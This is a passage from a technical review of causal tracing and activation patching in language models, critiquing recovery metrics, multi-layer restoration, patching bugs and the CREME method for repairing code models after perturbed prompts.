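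Noise made important heads look less important in this task, but it raised the MLP peak in factual recall. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative. It shows that noise can disrupt attention heads in one small model, which makes a similar disruption of the MLPs in GPT-2 XL plausible, but they did not test for that directly.

### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The logit difference compares the right answer $r$ with a particular wrong one $r'$, such as "Paris" with "Kyoto":

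$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r'), \qquad \text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{restored}} - \mathrm{LD}_*}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_*}$$

The asterisk again marks the corrupted run. When the corruption is noise, there is no obvious wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the wrong answer from the paired prompt.

The importance of the last subject token relative to the subject's middle tokens can be expressed as a ratio. It is the sum of the MLP effects over all layers at the last subject token, divided by the corresponding sum for the middle tokens. The effects were measured with windows of five layers. A ratio above 1 means that the last token matters more.

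| Corruption | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Under noise, the last subject token has the largest summed recovery by one metric but not by the other. This weakens the claim that the MLPs' contribution is concentrated at that token. It does not show that the middle-layer peak moves to another token, because the sums include the first few layers, where MLPs matter for any task.

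Probability exaggerates differences of this kind when the right answer starts out unlikely. Suppose the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of 2%. If restoring one token raises the answer's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1, its probability rises by 3.3 points. If restoring another token raises the log-odds by 2, the probability rises by 11.1 points, which is more than three times the gain for twice the increase in log-odds.

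Measuring recovery by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the probability of the right name in the "John and Mary" task. Under a swap, that probability was only 0.03, so restoring one of these heads could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant below −0.027. One of the two heads reached only −0.022 and was missed. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and both heads were missed, but logit difference still detected them.

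KL divergence, which they also tried on this task, compares the whole distribution over next tokens with that of the clean run:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_v P_{\text{clean}}(v)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(v)}{P(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and the effect of a restoration is how much the divergence falls. When the second "John" was swapped, both harmful heads could be identified using KL divergence. The metric can be calculated without choosing a wrong answer, but it is also affected by changes in the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the question.

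Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for most purposes. It cancels the effect of any component that raises the logits of all names, or all cities, equally. But it also depends on $r'$, so a restoration that only makes "Kyoto" less likely improves the score without making "Paris" the model's answer.

### When five layers do more than their sum

Restoring a window of layers together often has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP separately, summed the effects over neighbouring layers, and compared this sum with the effect of restoring the same layers jointly. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave a fairly weak peak,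 at layer 15. With the other metric and the other corruption too, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak.

Suppose, for example, that five neighbouring MLPs each add 0.4 to the logit difference when clean. Also suppose that any of them left corrupted cancels 0.05 of what a restored MLP below it has added, because the corrupted MLP is still reacting to a mostly corrupted stream.

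- Restoring only the lowest MLP leaves four corrupted ones above it, for a net gain of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.20.
- The other four, restored one at a time, give 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40.
- The five single gains sum to 1.50.
- Restoring all five together leaves no corrupted MLP in the group, so the gain is 5 × 0.4 = 2.00.

The joint effect is a third larger than the sum of the individual effects, but measuring by probability can produce an excess even when the layers do not interact. Suppose the right answer starts at 5%, and restoring each MLP adds 0.4 to its log-odds regardless of the others. Restoring one MLP raises the probability to 7.3%, a gain of 2.3 points, and five such gains add up to 11.4 points. Restoring all five together raises it to 28.0%, a gain of 23.0 points, which is about twice that sum.

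More generally, suppose a restoration changes the output of component $i$ by $\delta_i$. To a second-order approximation,

$$\text{joint effect} - \sum_i \text{single effect}_i \;\approx\; \sum_{i<j} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, \delta_j$$

where $H_{ij}$ describes how a change in one component alters the effect of a change in another. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, point out that experiments on one component at a time miss these cross terms. They study a faster method that estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient instead of carrying it out. They trace most of its error to the response of the network downstream, with little coming from the patched component itself. Even a single-layer effect therefore depends on what the later layers do with the restored output.

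A large effect from restoring several layers together may reflect a computation spread over those layers, or it may come from keeping corrupted information out of part of the network. Zhang and Nanda mention both possibilities, and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single-layer effects does not distinguish them. They advise researchers to restore single layers first, use windows only if the single-layer effects are small, and attribute the result to the whole window.

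### Searching for sets of components

Windows contain adjacent layers only because that is convenient. The most important combination might be an MLP in layer 5 and another in layer 20. There are far too many combinations to try, since 384 attention heads, the number in GPT-2 medium, already allow more than $10^{19}$ sets of ten. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, therefore let an optimiser search for the set. They copy states in the opposite direction from causal tracing, from an altered run into an intact one, and give each component a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1:

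$$\bar{h}_i = (1 - m_i)\, f_i(\bar{g}_i) + m_i\, h'_i$$

Here $f_i(\bar{g}_i)$ is what the component would compute from its current input, and $h'_i$ is its state in the altered run. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once to maximise the effect on the output. Penalty terms push each weight towards 0 or 1 and keep the set small.

On a test of gender bias in GPT-2 medium, the search chose 40% of the attention heads and reached a score of 0.233. Picking the heads with the largest individual effects gave 0.205. Adding the most useful head one at a time gave 0.237 but took almost six hours instead of a minute and a half. Testing attention heads separately therefore lowered the score modestly.

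On 200 facts in GPT-2 small, with at most 5% of MLP neurons chosen, the reported score was 1,790 for the neurons chosen by the search and 66 for the individually strongest neurons. The paper defines this score as a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so the figures must come from another formula, probably a ratio. The bias score is explicitly defined as a ratio, and it reaches $6.6 \times 10^{11}$ in GPT-2 XL.

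Yan and colleagues interpret such growth as a strongly non-linear effect of MLP neurons. But a ratio of probabilities grows exponentially even when each neuron adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so part of the growth may come from the metric. They tested facts only on GPT-2 small and a reduced version of it, so the results do not show whether the middle layers of GPT-2 XL work as a group.

### Small gaps and large percentages

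When the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is small, a small gain can give a high recovery. Suppose that restoring a state raises the probability of the right answer by 0.03 for two facts. For the first, the clean and corrupted probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10, so recovery is 0.03/0.70, or about 4%. For the second, they are 0.14 and 0.10, so recovery is 0.03/0.04, or 75%. An error of 0.01 in the gain would change the second figure by 25 percentage points but the first by less than two.

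The same thing can happen with code. If a model solves 66 of 164 problems in the clean run and 63 in the corrupted run, one additional program that happens to pass counts as 33% recovery.

Dividing by the corrupted probability alone is riskier still. Zhang and Nanda reproduced such a score from earlier work on arithmetic and found an extremely sharp peak when they swapped the numbers. The swap had made the right answer very unlikely, so the score divided by a number close to zero. A rise of 0.02 counts as a 2,000% gain from 0.001 but only a 20% gain from 0.10. Reporting the clean, corrupted and restored values next to the percentage makes such cases easy to spot.

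### Ceilings, floors and broken patches

A useful first control is to restore the chosen tokens at every layer. If the corruption affects only the subject and the experimenter restores all the subject's states, every later token receives clean information, so the clean answer must return exactly or the code is faulty. If the experimenter restores fewer tokens, recovery may be incomplete, but it still serves as a ceiling for judging single layers. Recovering 15% at one layer is much more impressive when all layers together recover 20% than when they recover 90%.

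The floor is the recovery measured after inserting a vector with no relevant information, such as a random vector with the same norm as the clean state. The norms should match because a vector with a larger norm has more influence on the residual stream. Even with matched norms, a random vector may disrupt the model far more than a real state would, which can set the floor too low. A clean state from an unrelated prompt is a stricter test because it is typical of the states the model produces and differs only in content.

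Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used the random-vector control on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had a model work through each problem step by step, then copied one hidden state at a time from that run into a second run in which the model had to answer directly. LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written steps and 8.7% without. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copied state produced the right answer. This was also true for all but six of the roughly 200 problems that the model got wrong with written steps.

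When the researchers replaced the successful states with random vectors of equal length, 20.7% of the patches still worked. The content of the state therefore mattered for most successful patches, but in about a fifth of them, either a disturbance was enough or the model could have answered the problem directly.

The 99.5% figure needs more caution, because it counts a problem as recovered if any one of its patches succeeds. With 150 tokens and 16 layers, there are 2,400 attempts per problem. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 99% of the problems. The share of patches that worked is more informative, and it ranged from 18.2% to 32.7% across LLaMA's layers. Successes were much rarer when the written steps had led to a wrong answer.

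Implausibly high recovery can be a sign of a bug in the patching code. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, appended either a right or a wrong answer to each of 300 questions and copied states from the right-answer runs into the wrong-answer runs. StableLM-2 1.6B recovered at every layer, including the first, with an average recovery of 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín found that the code numbered the saved states differently from the model's layers, so it inserted nearly finished states at every layer. Marín excluded the result and reported that no layer gave consistent recovery in the other two models, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B.

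Recovery can legitimately exceed 1, contrary to Marín's rule. Restoring a few heads in the "John and Mary" task gave 1.04, and a partial restoration can overshoot if it brings back helpful components but not the harmful ones that normally counteract them. Zhang and Nanda say only that recovery "typically" lies between 0 and 1. Still, an average of 1.38, with high recovery at every layer, is a good reason to suspect the code.

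The results that Marín kept also look doubtful. According to the paper, the right and wrong runs differ only in their last token. Earlier tokens can't attend to it, so their states are the same in both runs. Replacing the last token's state in the wrong run with its state from the right run should therefore give a recovery of 1 at every layer, but recovery in LLaMA-2 is near 0. The runs may have differed in more than one token, since the sample answers in the paper are whole sentences. The near-zero recovery is weak evidence against localisation until a patch with a known result gives that result.

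### Why did patching work in Llama-3 and not in Qwen?

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed names in GSM8K problems or rewrote numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". For each model, they took 60 problems that the model had solved before the change but not after. At each layer, they replaced the states of the changed tokens with the states from the original problem. They also set the output of one MLP at a time to zero.

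| Model | Rescued by clean states | Rescued by silencing an MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43 of 60 (71.7%) | 46 of 60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that failures are localised in Llama-3 and spread out in the other two models. But in Llama-3, silencing an MLP rescued slightly more answers than restoring the clean states did, even though silencing provides no information about the original problem. Many of these wrong answers may have been so unstable that almost any disturbance could make them correct again. The main results do not include a random-vector baseline, which would have tested this.

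Qwen's zero recovery is hard to interpret without a test that restores all layers, which would have shown whether the patch could work at all. Restoring the changed tokens in an early layer should turn the problem almost back into the original, which Qwen could solve. It never helped, perhaps because the damage had already spread or because the patch was misaligned. "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens, which shifts the positions of the words after them.

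Han and colleagues also tried to repair the failures by adding a correction vector to the hidden states. This fixed 12.2% of failures in Llama-3, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. They take this as support for their classification, but unstable answers would also be easier to repair, so the ranking fits either explanation.

### When standard tracing finds nothing

The corruption can also cause a flat curve. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) studied LLaVa, a model that answers questions about pictures and converts each picture into 576 visual tokens. They added noise to all of these tokens and to the words that refer to the picture, such as "this building". No restoration brought back the answer, even with windows of ten layers.

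They then left the picture intact and replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so that the question no longer depended on the picture. Restoring a single MLP was now enough, and the effect appeared in layers 1 to 4. The text-only model LLaMA, which has the same architecture as LLaVa's language component, needed windows of five and showed its effect in layers 4 to 7. LLaVa therefore did have layers where restoration mattered. Standard tracing had failed because, with hundreds of noisy tokens, restoring a few states left too much damage.

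Basu and colleagues conclude that LLaVa retrieves stored facts from earlier layers than LLaMA does. However, the new corruption changes whether the question refers to the picture. Recovery in the first few layers may come from restoring the words "this building", and the model may retrieve the fact later.

Zhang and Nanda similarly found that their results depended on which names they corrupted. When they corrupted the second "John", they found at most one of the three name mover heads with any combination of method and metric. When they instead corrupted the first mentions of both names, they found all three with five of the six combinations.

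### Findings that hold up better

Zhang and Nanda still accept noise where no suitable replacement exists, and they do not claim that the results of noise-based tracing are illusory. Their criticisms also apply less to some of the evidence for factual recall. Meng and colleagues found the early site in the same place when they extended the noise to the next token. Their severed-MLP test compares freezing MLPs with freezing attention under the same noise and metric, so an inflated scale alone would not explain the difference. Park and Jo's silencing experiment needs no noise, but it supports the early site only in diffusion models.

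This evidence supports a role for MLPs over a range of lower and middle layers while the model processes the subject. How large that role appears, and how concentrated it is at the last subject token, depends on the method. These effects occur in more than one model: Zhang and Nanda also found the sharper peak under noise in GPT-2 large, and in GPT-J, measuring probability again put more emphasis on the last subject token than measuring logit difference did.

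Noise and replacement agree more on some tasks than on others. When GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year, the two methods mostly identified different attention heads, and the heads found by replacement matched earlier work better.

Results were more stable on a small Python task. A four-layer model without MLPs had to fill in the next argument name in a function's documentation by copying it from the function's definition. Zhang and Nanda tried noise and replacement with each of the three metrics. The lists of important heads varied, but two heads in the last layer appeared in all six. Earlier work had found that these two heads move the argument's name to the position where the model predicts it.

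## Restoring whole layers when a changed prompt breaks generated code

Filling in an argument name takes one token, and the four-layer model could do it by copying. Liu and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to whole programs. Their method, CREME (Code Robustness Enhancement via Model Editing), starts with a prompt that a model can often solve and a slightly altered version on which it does much worse. They look for the layer where restoring the states from the original prompt repairs the program, then edit that layer's weights. This is the closest work on code to the experiments on facts, but it measures recovery by Pass@1 instead of the probability of "Seattle".

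### A mistyped word and a wrong program

One task asks for 2 to the power n, modulo p, which is the remainder after dividing 2ⁿ by p. From the original prompt, the model correctly writes `pow(2, n, p)`. When the prompt has a typing error in "modulo", the model writes `(n * 2) % p`. For n = 3 and p = 5, the first program returns 3 (8 mod 5) and the second returns 1 (6 mod 5).

The wrong program still takes a remainder, so the model seems to have interpreted the mistyped word correctly. The program's error is in the power, although the typo was elsewhere in the prompt. We therefore can't assume that such failures come from misinterpreting the altered word.

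The altered prompts follow *NLPerturbator* (2024), which studies how realistic variations in wording affect code models and includes a tool for applying each kind of variation to a set of prompts. Liu and colleagues used 20 kinds, including dropped letters, keyboard slips, missing prepositions, swapped words and rephrased sentences. Some combine two errors, such as a dropped letter and a keyboard slip.

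Most of these changes do limited damage. Across six code models, *NLPerturbator* reports losses of 4.8% to 6.1% on average and 21.2% at worst. Liu and colleagues wanted clear failures, so they kept only the prompts whose pass rate (Pass@1 for a single task) fell by at least 0.3 after the change.

### Choosing the key layer

The search for the key layer has five steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens.
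2. Run it on the perturbed prompt, and at one layer overwrite the states of the whole prompt with the recorded ones.
3. Let the model generate programs from there, and run the task's tests on them.
4. Do the same at every layer, and score each layer with a restoration-improvement ratio, which measures the gain in Pass@1 over the perturbed run.
5. Take the layer with the highest score as the key layer. If several layers tie, take the one where the states of the two prompts are furthest apart.

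The ratio's denominator is the same for every layer of a given task, so CREME picks the layer with the highest pass rate. Because CREME restores every position at once, it can find a layer but not a position. Meng and colleagues could find both because they restored one token's state at a time.

The rule for ties comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, who wanted to stop models from complying with harmful requests. They compared the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe response and selected the layer with the greatest distance between them:

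$$l^* = \arg\max_l \left\lVert h_{\text{safe}}^{(l)} - h_{\text{unsafe}}^{(l)} \right\rVert_2$$

In Mistral-7B, this rule picked the last layer. A distance shows where two runs differ without intervening on either, so when CREME uses it to break a tie, the choice among the tied layers does not rest on a causal test.

### Training one matrix on one pair of prompts

Liu and colleagues then change a single matrix in the key layer, the second matrix of its MLP, and leave all other weights as they were. In the key-value reading, this matrix holds the value vectors. They train it on one pair of prompts to reduce

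$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

The alignment loss falls as the perturbed prompt's states at the key layer approach those of the original prompt. The preservation loss penalises changes to the original prompt's states. Training lasts at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss does not improve for three steps in a row.

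The edit thus trains the model to approximate the effect of the restoration without manual intervention. The training needs no correct program, but choosing the layer requires the task's tests. To see whether the repair generalises, Liu and colleagues edit the model on one task and test it on other tasks with the same kind of perturbation. They repeat this using each task in turn for the edit.

### How much of the loss the edit repairs

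Liu and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7b and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval and on a manually verified set of 427 problems from MBPP. MBPP is a collection of Python exercises with shorter and more uniform prompts than HumanEval's.

They compared CREME with four other methods on prompts with missing prepositions and on prompts with both a dropped letter and a keyboard slip. Self-Denoising has the model clean up the prompt before solving it. The LoRA baseline adds small trainable matrices to the model and trains them to bring the middle-layer states of perturbed and original prompts closer together. ROME, which Meng and colleagues developed for rewriting facts, and DINM, a detoxification method from Wang and colleagues, each edit one MLP output matrix, using a correct program as the target.

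Two models, two benchmarks and two perturbations give eight settings. The table shows simple averages over them.

| Method | Average Pass@1 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, unedited model | 68.7% | |
| Perturbed prompts, unedited model | 23.4% | |
| Self-Denoising | 17.6% | −13% |
| DINM | 26.7% | 7% |
| ROME | 29.5% | 13% |
| LoRA | 33.9% | 23% |
| CREME | 37.3% | 31% |

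Liu and colleagues report that CREME raises Pass@1 by 63%. That figure averages the relative gains in the eight settings, which range from 38% to 108%. The average absolute gain is about 14 percentage points, out of a gap of 45. The same absolute gain is also a larger relative gain when the starting point is low. For Qwen on MBPP, CREME raised Pass@1 from 19.0% to 39.6% after the combined typing errors, a gain of 21 points, or 108% in relative terms. After missing prepositions, it raised Pass@1 from 37.5% to 54.8%, a gain of 17 points, or 46%.

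CREME had the highest score in seven of the eight settings, though it led ROME by only 0.2 points in one of them. It closed about 30% of the gap on tasks not used for editing, averaged over all 20 kinds of perturbation. It did worst on rephrased sentences, at 16%.

The edit did little harm to performance on the original prompts. Liu and colleagues checked 40 edits for each combination of model and benchmark, and Pass@1 changed by between −0.22 and +0.68 percentage points. A general improvement in programming ability would have raised scores on the original prompts too, so the edit specifically improved how the models handle perturbed prompts.

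### Where the key layers fell

Liu and colleagues also counted how often each layer was the key layer. They conclude that the layers sensitive to perturbations cluster in the middle and deeper parts of both networks.

In CodeLlama, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, layer 28 won 101 of 351 searches and layer 30 won 46. The other 204 wins are scattered over most of the network, with 145 in the lower half and 59 in the upper half. The average position is 18.9, but layers 18 to 20 won only 11 searches in total. The standard deviation is 10.1, compared with 9.2 if every layer won equally often. "Middle to deep" is therefore a poor description of CodeLlama's results.

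The pattern is clearer in Qwen, which has 28 layers. Layer 17 was selected in about three out of ten searches, and the selected layer's position had a standard deviation of 6.6, compared with 8.1 for an even spread. But the location varied with the kind of perturbation. For word edits, which include keyboard typos and synonyms, layer 26 was selected in 37 searches and layer 17 in 31.

Liu and colleagues suggest that specialised regions of the network process information related to robustness. The next three difficulties concern inferring such a region from the layer with the most recovery.

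### From a layer to its MLP

CREME restores whole hidden states but edits an MLP. The hidden state at layer 17 includes the summed outputs of every attention module and MLP up to that layer, so a repair there could come from any of them, and the MLP in layer 17 may not have contributed.

CREME has no counterpart to the severed-MLP test or the separate restorations that Meng and colleagues used for facts. It follows Wang and colleagues in editing the second MLP matrix. Their reasons were that this matrix has final control over a layer's output and that earlier research had found such matrices important for spreading knowledge through the model.

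The first reason explains why the matrix is convenient to edit, since any change to it goes straight into the residual stream. The second depends on studies of facts and toxic language. Neither shows that the key layer's MLP plays a special role in handling a mistyped programming task.

### Restoring the whole prompt at any layer repairs the first token

Restoring every prompt token at once has a consequence that one can deduce from the architecture, without an experiment. Write $S^{(l)}$ for the states of all prompt tokens after layer $l$ in the original run and $S_*^{(l)}$ for those in the perturbed run. Each layer computes its states from the states below it:

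$$S^{(k)} = F_k\left(S^{(k-1)}\right)$$

If the two prompts have the same number of tokens and the experimenter replaces $S_*^{(l)}$ with $S^{(l)}$, layer $l+1$ receives the same input as in the original run and produces the same output, and so does every layer above it. The last prompt token therefore reaches its original final state whichever layer is restored, and the model gives the first generated token the same probabilities as for the original prompt. If Liu and colleagues had scored only that token, every layer would have shown full recovery.

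The layers can differ only from the second generated token on. As the model processes each new token, the attention module in every layer reads the prompt's states from the layer below. With the embeddings as $S^{(0)}$, the module in layer $k$ reads

$$\begin{cases} S_*^{(k-1)} & \text{if } k \le l \quad \text{(still perturbed)} \\ S^{(k-1)} & \text{if } k > l \quad \text{(original)} \end{cases}$$

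With CodeLlama's layers numbered from 0, restoring the states after layer 5 leaves 6 of the 32 attention modules processing the perturbed prompt, while restoring them after layer 28 leaves 29.

In the modulo task, for example, both programs could begin with the same indentation and the word `return`. Restoring the states after the last layer would then affect only the prediction of the indentation, which was already correct. The model chooses between `pow` and an opening bracket after `return`, when all 32 attention modules attend to the perturbed prompt.

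Restoring a lower layer gives the later tokens every original state that restoring a higher layer would, plus others. Recovery should therefore be highest at the bottom of the network and fall towards the top. A higher layer can still produce more recovery if the additional original states do harm, if the two prompts are misaligned, or by chance. A decline towards the top would follow from how much of the prompt each restoration repairs, so it would not show that the lower layers specialise in coping with typing errors.

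CodeLlama's key layers only partly fit this expectation. Excluding layers 28 and 30, layers in the lower half of the network won more than twice as often as those in the upper half. But restoring layer 0 or layer 1 should bring back almost everything, and layer 0 won only 7 times while layer 1 never won.

The rule for ties could explain both observations. If many layers tie for the highest pass rate, CREME picks the one where the two prompts' states are furthest apart. That may well be a late layer, since differences between two runs often build up as the layers add to the residual stream. If CREME picked layer 28 this way, that would show only that restoring it worked as well as restoring any lower layer, not that the problem lies there. The counts of key layers don't separate ties from outright wins, so they can't confirm this explanation.

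#### Prompts of different lengths

The deduction is exact only if the prompts line up, and many perturbations change the number of tokens. Removing a preposition, for example, usually shortens the prompt by one token. Liu and colleagues pad prompts on the left, so prompts of different lengths line up at the end. If the restoration uses the same alignment, the perturbed prompt's positions receive all the original states except the first token's. The higher layers then process the original prompt without its first token, so the first generated token should be close to the original prediction.

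Aligning the prompts at the start would be much worse, because the last position would receive the state of the original prompt's second-to-last token, and the model would continue as if the prompt had ended one token early.

Typing errors tend to lengthen the prompt instead, because the tokenizer splits an unfamiliar string into more tokens. The original prompt is then shorter, and left-padding it would put meaningless padding states into the first positions of the perturbed run. The damage from these states could vary by layer, which would produce differences in recovery even if all layers handled the prompt equally well.

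#### The same pattern in maths problems

Experiments on maths problems broadly support the deduction. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), Labiosa, Buff and colleagues added typing errors to GSM8K problems and kept those that a model solved without the errors but not with them. They then inserted the states from the original problem at one layer at a time and counted how many problems the model solved. The models wrote out their reasoning, so the answer depended on many generated tokens, as it does with code.

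In Llama-3-8B, recovery peaked at layer 1 and stayed above the baseline only up to layer 8. In Phi-3.5, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, it peaked in layers 1 to 8. They also tested Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers:

| Restored in Qwen2.5-14B | Problems recovered |
|---|---|
| All layers together | 85.0% |
| One layer in the lowest third (average) | 73.1% |
| One layer in the middle third (average) | 71.1% |
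| One layer in the highest third (average) | 42.3% |
| The last layer | 26.2% |
| Random states instead of clean ones | 20.5% |

Restoring the last layer did little better than random states, which is expected if it repairs only the first generated token. Restoring all layers should have recovered every problem if the prompts had lined up perfectly. It did not, possibly because some typing errors changed the number of tokens.

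Layer 23, in the middle of the network, had the highest recovery rate of any single layer, at 82.1%. With only 84 problems, a recovery rate of 73% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 48 layers could reach 82% by chance.

Labiosa and colleagues also measured how far the states of the two runs diverged at each layer. In Llama-3 and Phi-3.5, restoration tended to help least where the states diverged most, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.88. They measured divergence by the angle between averaged states, whereas CREME uses a distance, and they did not test code. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of breaking ties by distance, because in these two models a similar rule would have favoured layers that were generally poor places to restore.

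### The best of 32 layers can win by luck

A search over many layers can also find a key layer where none exists. Imagine that a model solves a perturbed task 20% of the time, and that restoring any of its 32 layers makes no difference. The experimenter samples five programs per layer. The probability that at least three of the five pass at a given layer is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.2^3\,0.8^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.2^4\,0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.058$$

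If the layers are independent, the probability that this happens at one or more of them is

$$1 - (1 - 0.058)^{32} \approx 0.85$$

Combined typing errors in the HumanEval prompts lowered CodeLlama's Pass@1 from 60% to 22%. With rates like these, three passes out of five would look like full recovery. The search would find a layer that seemed to close the whole gap in about 85% of such tasks, even if no layer had any effect.

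Liu and colleagues sampled programs at a temperature of 0.2, so the model mostly picked its most probable tokens. Repeated samples are often alike at this setting, which makes the results steadier but makes five samples less informative than five independent ones. In the extreme case, all five programs from a layer are identical and either all pass or all fail. If each layer then has a 20% chance of producing a passing program, the probability that at least one of the 32 layers scores five out of five is 99.9%.

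Sampling new programs with the highest-scoring layer restored would show whether its score was luck. With 200 new programs, a layer with no effect should fall back to about 20%, with a standard error of 3 points. Researchers could also choose the layer using some tasks and measure its recovery on others.

The selection of prompts raises a similar problem. If a model solves a task half the time with either wording, and each prompt is tested with ten programs, the pass rate will appear to drop by at least 0.3 in about 13% of such cases. The drop would tend to disappear on a second run even without any restoring or editing. A low temperature makes intermediate pass rates less common, but the threshold can't remove all of these cases.

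Liu and colleagues acknowledge that randomness could lead them to the wrong layer, so they combine results over many tasks. Luck alone does not explain the combined results, since by chance each layer in CodeLlama would have won about 11 times, and layer 28 won 101 times. Luck remains a plausible explanation for many of the scattered wins. Combining results also does not remove a bias that favours the same layer in every task, which the rule for ties could introduce.

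### Compared with a random middle layer

To test whether the choice of layer matters, Liu and colleagues edited a random middle layer instead of searching for one. They measured the average share of the gap that each edit closed on other tasks.

| Setting | Random middle layer | Key layer |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, HumanEval, typing errors | 0.230 | 0.277 |
| CodeLlama, HumanEval, missing prepositions | 0.231 | 0.319 |
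| CodeLlama, MBPP, typing errors | 0.300 | 0.341 |
| CodeLlama, MBPP, missing prepositions | 0.236 | 0.379 |
| Qwen, HumanEval, typing errors | 0.325 | 0.350 |
| Qwen, HumanEval, missing prepositions | 0.259 | 0.328 |
| Qwen, MBPP, typing errors | 0.307 | 0.477 |
| Qwen, MBPP, missing prepositions | 0.484 | 0.512 |
| Average | 0.297 | 0.373 |

The key layer did better than the random layer in all eight settings, so the search seems to provide useful information. But the random layer achieved about 80% of the key layer's average result, so most of the benefit came from the training procedure, which worked reasonably well at layers the search had not selected.

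Some of the differences are also small, with the random layer less than 0.03 behind in two settings. The full method's own score for Qwen on MBPP with typing errors differs by more than that between two parts of the paper. It is 0.477 here but 0.433 in the main comparison with other methods.

Liu and colleagues tested the CREME edit at only one alternative location, the random middle layer. DINM picks its layer by distance, but it also trains on a different target, so its lower score can't be attributed to the choice of layer. The study did not compare the key layer with its neighbours, with the deepest layers as a group, or with one fixed layer for all tasks. These comparisons matter especially for CodeLlama, where the search often picked layers 28 and 30. If deep layers are easier to edit, always using layer 28 might work as well as searching for the best layer for each task.

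Comparing edits at every layer would also show whether the pass rate after restoration predicts the pass rate after editing. The key layer's average advantage is some evidence that it does in this case, but leaves open whether recovery predicts repair in general.

### What the edit confirms

The edit shows that changing one MLP output matrix can make a model less sensitive to altered wording. The reduced sensitivity carries over from one task to others with the same kind of perturbation, and performance on the original prompts stays almost intact. This is a causal effect of the weights, however one interprets the search for the key layer.

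The edit does not show that the edited matrix caused the failures, or that it stored information about robustness before the training. An MLP at layer 28 can learn to cancel a disturbance that arose at layer 3, and doing so lowers the alignment loss wherever the disturbance came from.

The edit is also little evidence that any state represents the correctness of a program. The alignment loss uses only the hidden states of two prompts, so training would be the same if the original prompt led to a wrong program. CREME trains the model to process a perturbed prompt like the original one. In the modulo task, the model could succeed by recovering the request for a power of 2, without any internal signal that `pow(2, n, p)` is right.

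### Problems the model can't solve from any prompt

All the failures in this study come from tasks that the model could often solve, because a pass rate can fall by 0.3 only if it starts at 0.3 or higher. CodeLlama's Pass@1 with the original prompts was about 60% on the HumanEval tasks that Liu and colleagues used for their main comparison, but 30.4% on all of HumanEval.

CodeLlama's pass@10 on the original HumanEval prompts was 43.9%, so we would expect ten attempts to produce no correct program for more than half of the problems. Many of these problems have no successful run to copy states from, and restoring the original prompt's states would at best reproduce the original failure.

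Such failures may also have different causes. A model that goes wrong after a typing error has the necessary programming ability but fails to use it with the new wording. A model that fails with every wording may not have learned the algorithm it needs, may lose track of a long program, or may misunderstand the task. The layers where CREME repairs the first kind of failure need not be involved in the second. Studying the second kind by restoration would require a successful run on a different problem, such as a related one that the model can solve.

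## Restoring single states and MLP outputs in matched programs

CREME restores every state of the prompt at once, so a repaired program doesn't show which token or component made the difference. Two studies from 2026 restore much less at a time. Both compare closely matched programs instead of two wordings of a task, and both have the model output a short value, such as `True` or `5`, so they can measure logits instead of Pass@1.

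### Code that contradicts its own wording

For *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In the aligned version, the comment and names fit the code. The second version changes only a word in the comment and names, such as "even" to "odd". The third changes only the code, for example by replacing a 0 with a 1 in a test for even numbers. Four models predicted each program's output, and the table shows how often they were right.

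| Model | Aligned | Misleading wording | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

The average drop was 39.7 percentage points. Many of the wrong answers matched what the wording suggested, and for one combination of model and conflict, such answers made up 49% of all answers.

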